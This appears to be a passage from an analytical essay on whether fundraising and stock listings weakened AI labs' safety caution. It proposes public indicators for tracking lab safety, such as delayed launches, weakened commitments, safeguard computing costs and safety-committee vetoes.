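The labs did most of their loosening while raising money privately and showed most of their restraint as they prepared to go public. One would expect the opposite if investors' influence had simply grown as the listings approached. The attack on Hugging Face better explains the change in the summer of 2026, because it made the danger concrete, brought in state investigators and gave cautious people inside the labs a stronger case.

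The table cannot show that fundraising caused the earlier changes. Between October 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI agreed or completed a large funding deal, restructured, or filed for a listing at least six times in total. If those events had been evenly spaced, every date in the period would have been within about two months of one, so almost any decision would look as if it had followed an investor's demand. Timing is convincing only when a document also ties the money to the change, as was the case for OpenAI's restructuring and Amodei's message about the Gulf.

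A comparison with labs that don't depend on outside funding rounds would be more informative. Google funds its AI research largely from its other businesses. If its safety policy loosened in the same way and at about the same time, competition would be a more likely cause than fundraising. The comparison would be imperfect because Google has shareholders too.

### What outsiders could track

An AI lab publishes nothing as easy to track as a lender's interest rate. Its caution shows up mainly in occasional decisions, many of them private. If a lab holds back a model, the public may never learn that it existed. The dangers also grow as models improve. A lab that tested every model for four weeks in both 2024 and 2026 would nominally have kept its standard, but the later models would have needed much more testing. An outsider could still follow some things.

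| Indicator | Recent example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Launches delayed or cancelled | GPT-6.1 Astra | A lab may drop a poor product and call it caution |
| Time between finding a serious danger and launch | A few weeks for GPT-6 Astra | Labs seldom publish the first date |
| Safety commitments weakened or kept | Anthropic's promise to pause | Vague commitments are hard to break |
| Computing spent on safeguards | About 20% on top of monitored work at OpenAI | No agreed standard, and costs should fall as methods improve |
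| Use of the guardians' powers | No publicly known veto of a release | Guardians may succeed by persuasion |

Written commitments are the easiest part of a lab's behavior to track. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by the research group SaferAI, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Repeating the scoring each year would show whether a lab's promises were getting weaker, though not whether it kept them. California now requires large developers to publish and justify any important change to their safety framework within 30 days, so they can no longer legally weaken it in secret.

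Evaluators embedded in a lab could check whether it keeps its promises, if the lab lets them publish their findings. A report that the lab had overruled its safety staff before a profitable launch would be better evidence of mission drift than any change to its mission statement.

The powers of the bodies meant to protect a lab's mission are the hardest to judge. If OpenAI's safety committee never halts a release, its members may be timid, or managers may be dropping risky plans because they expect a veto. ACCION said nothing about Compartamos's board meetings, which left the same uncertainty. OpenAI's committee could remove some of it by publishing each year how many releases it reviewed and how often it asked for a delay or a change, without naming the models.
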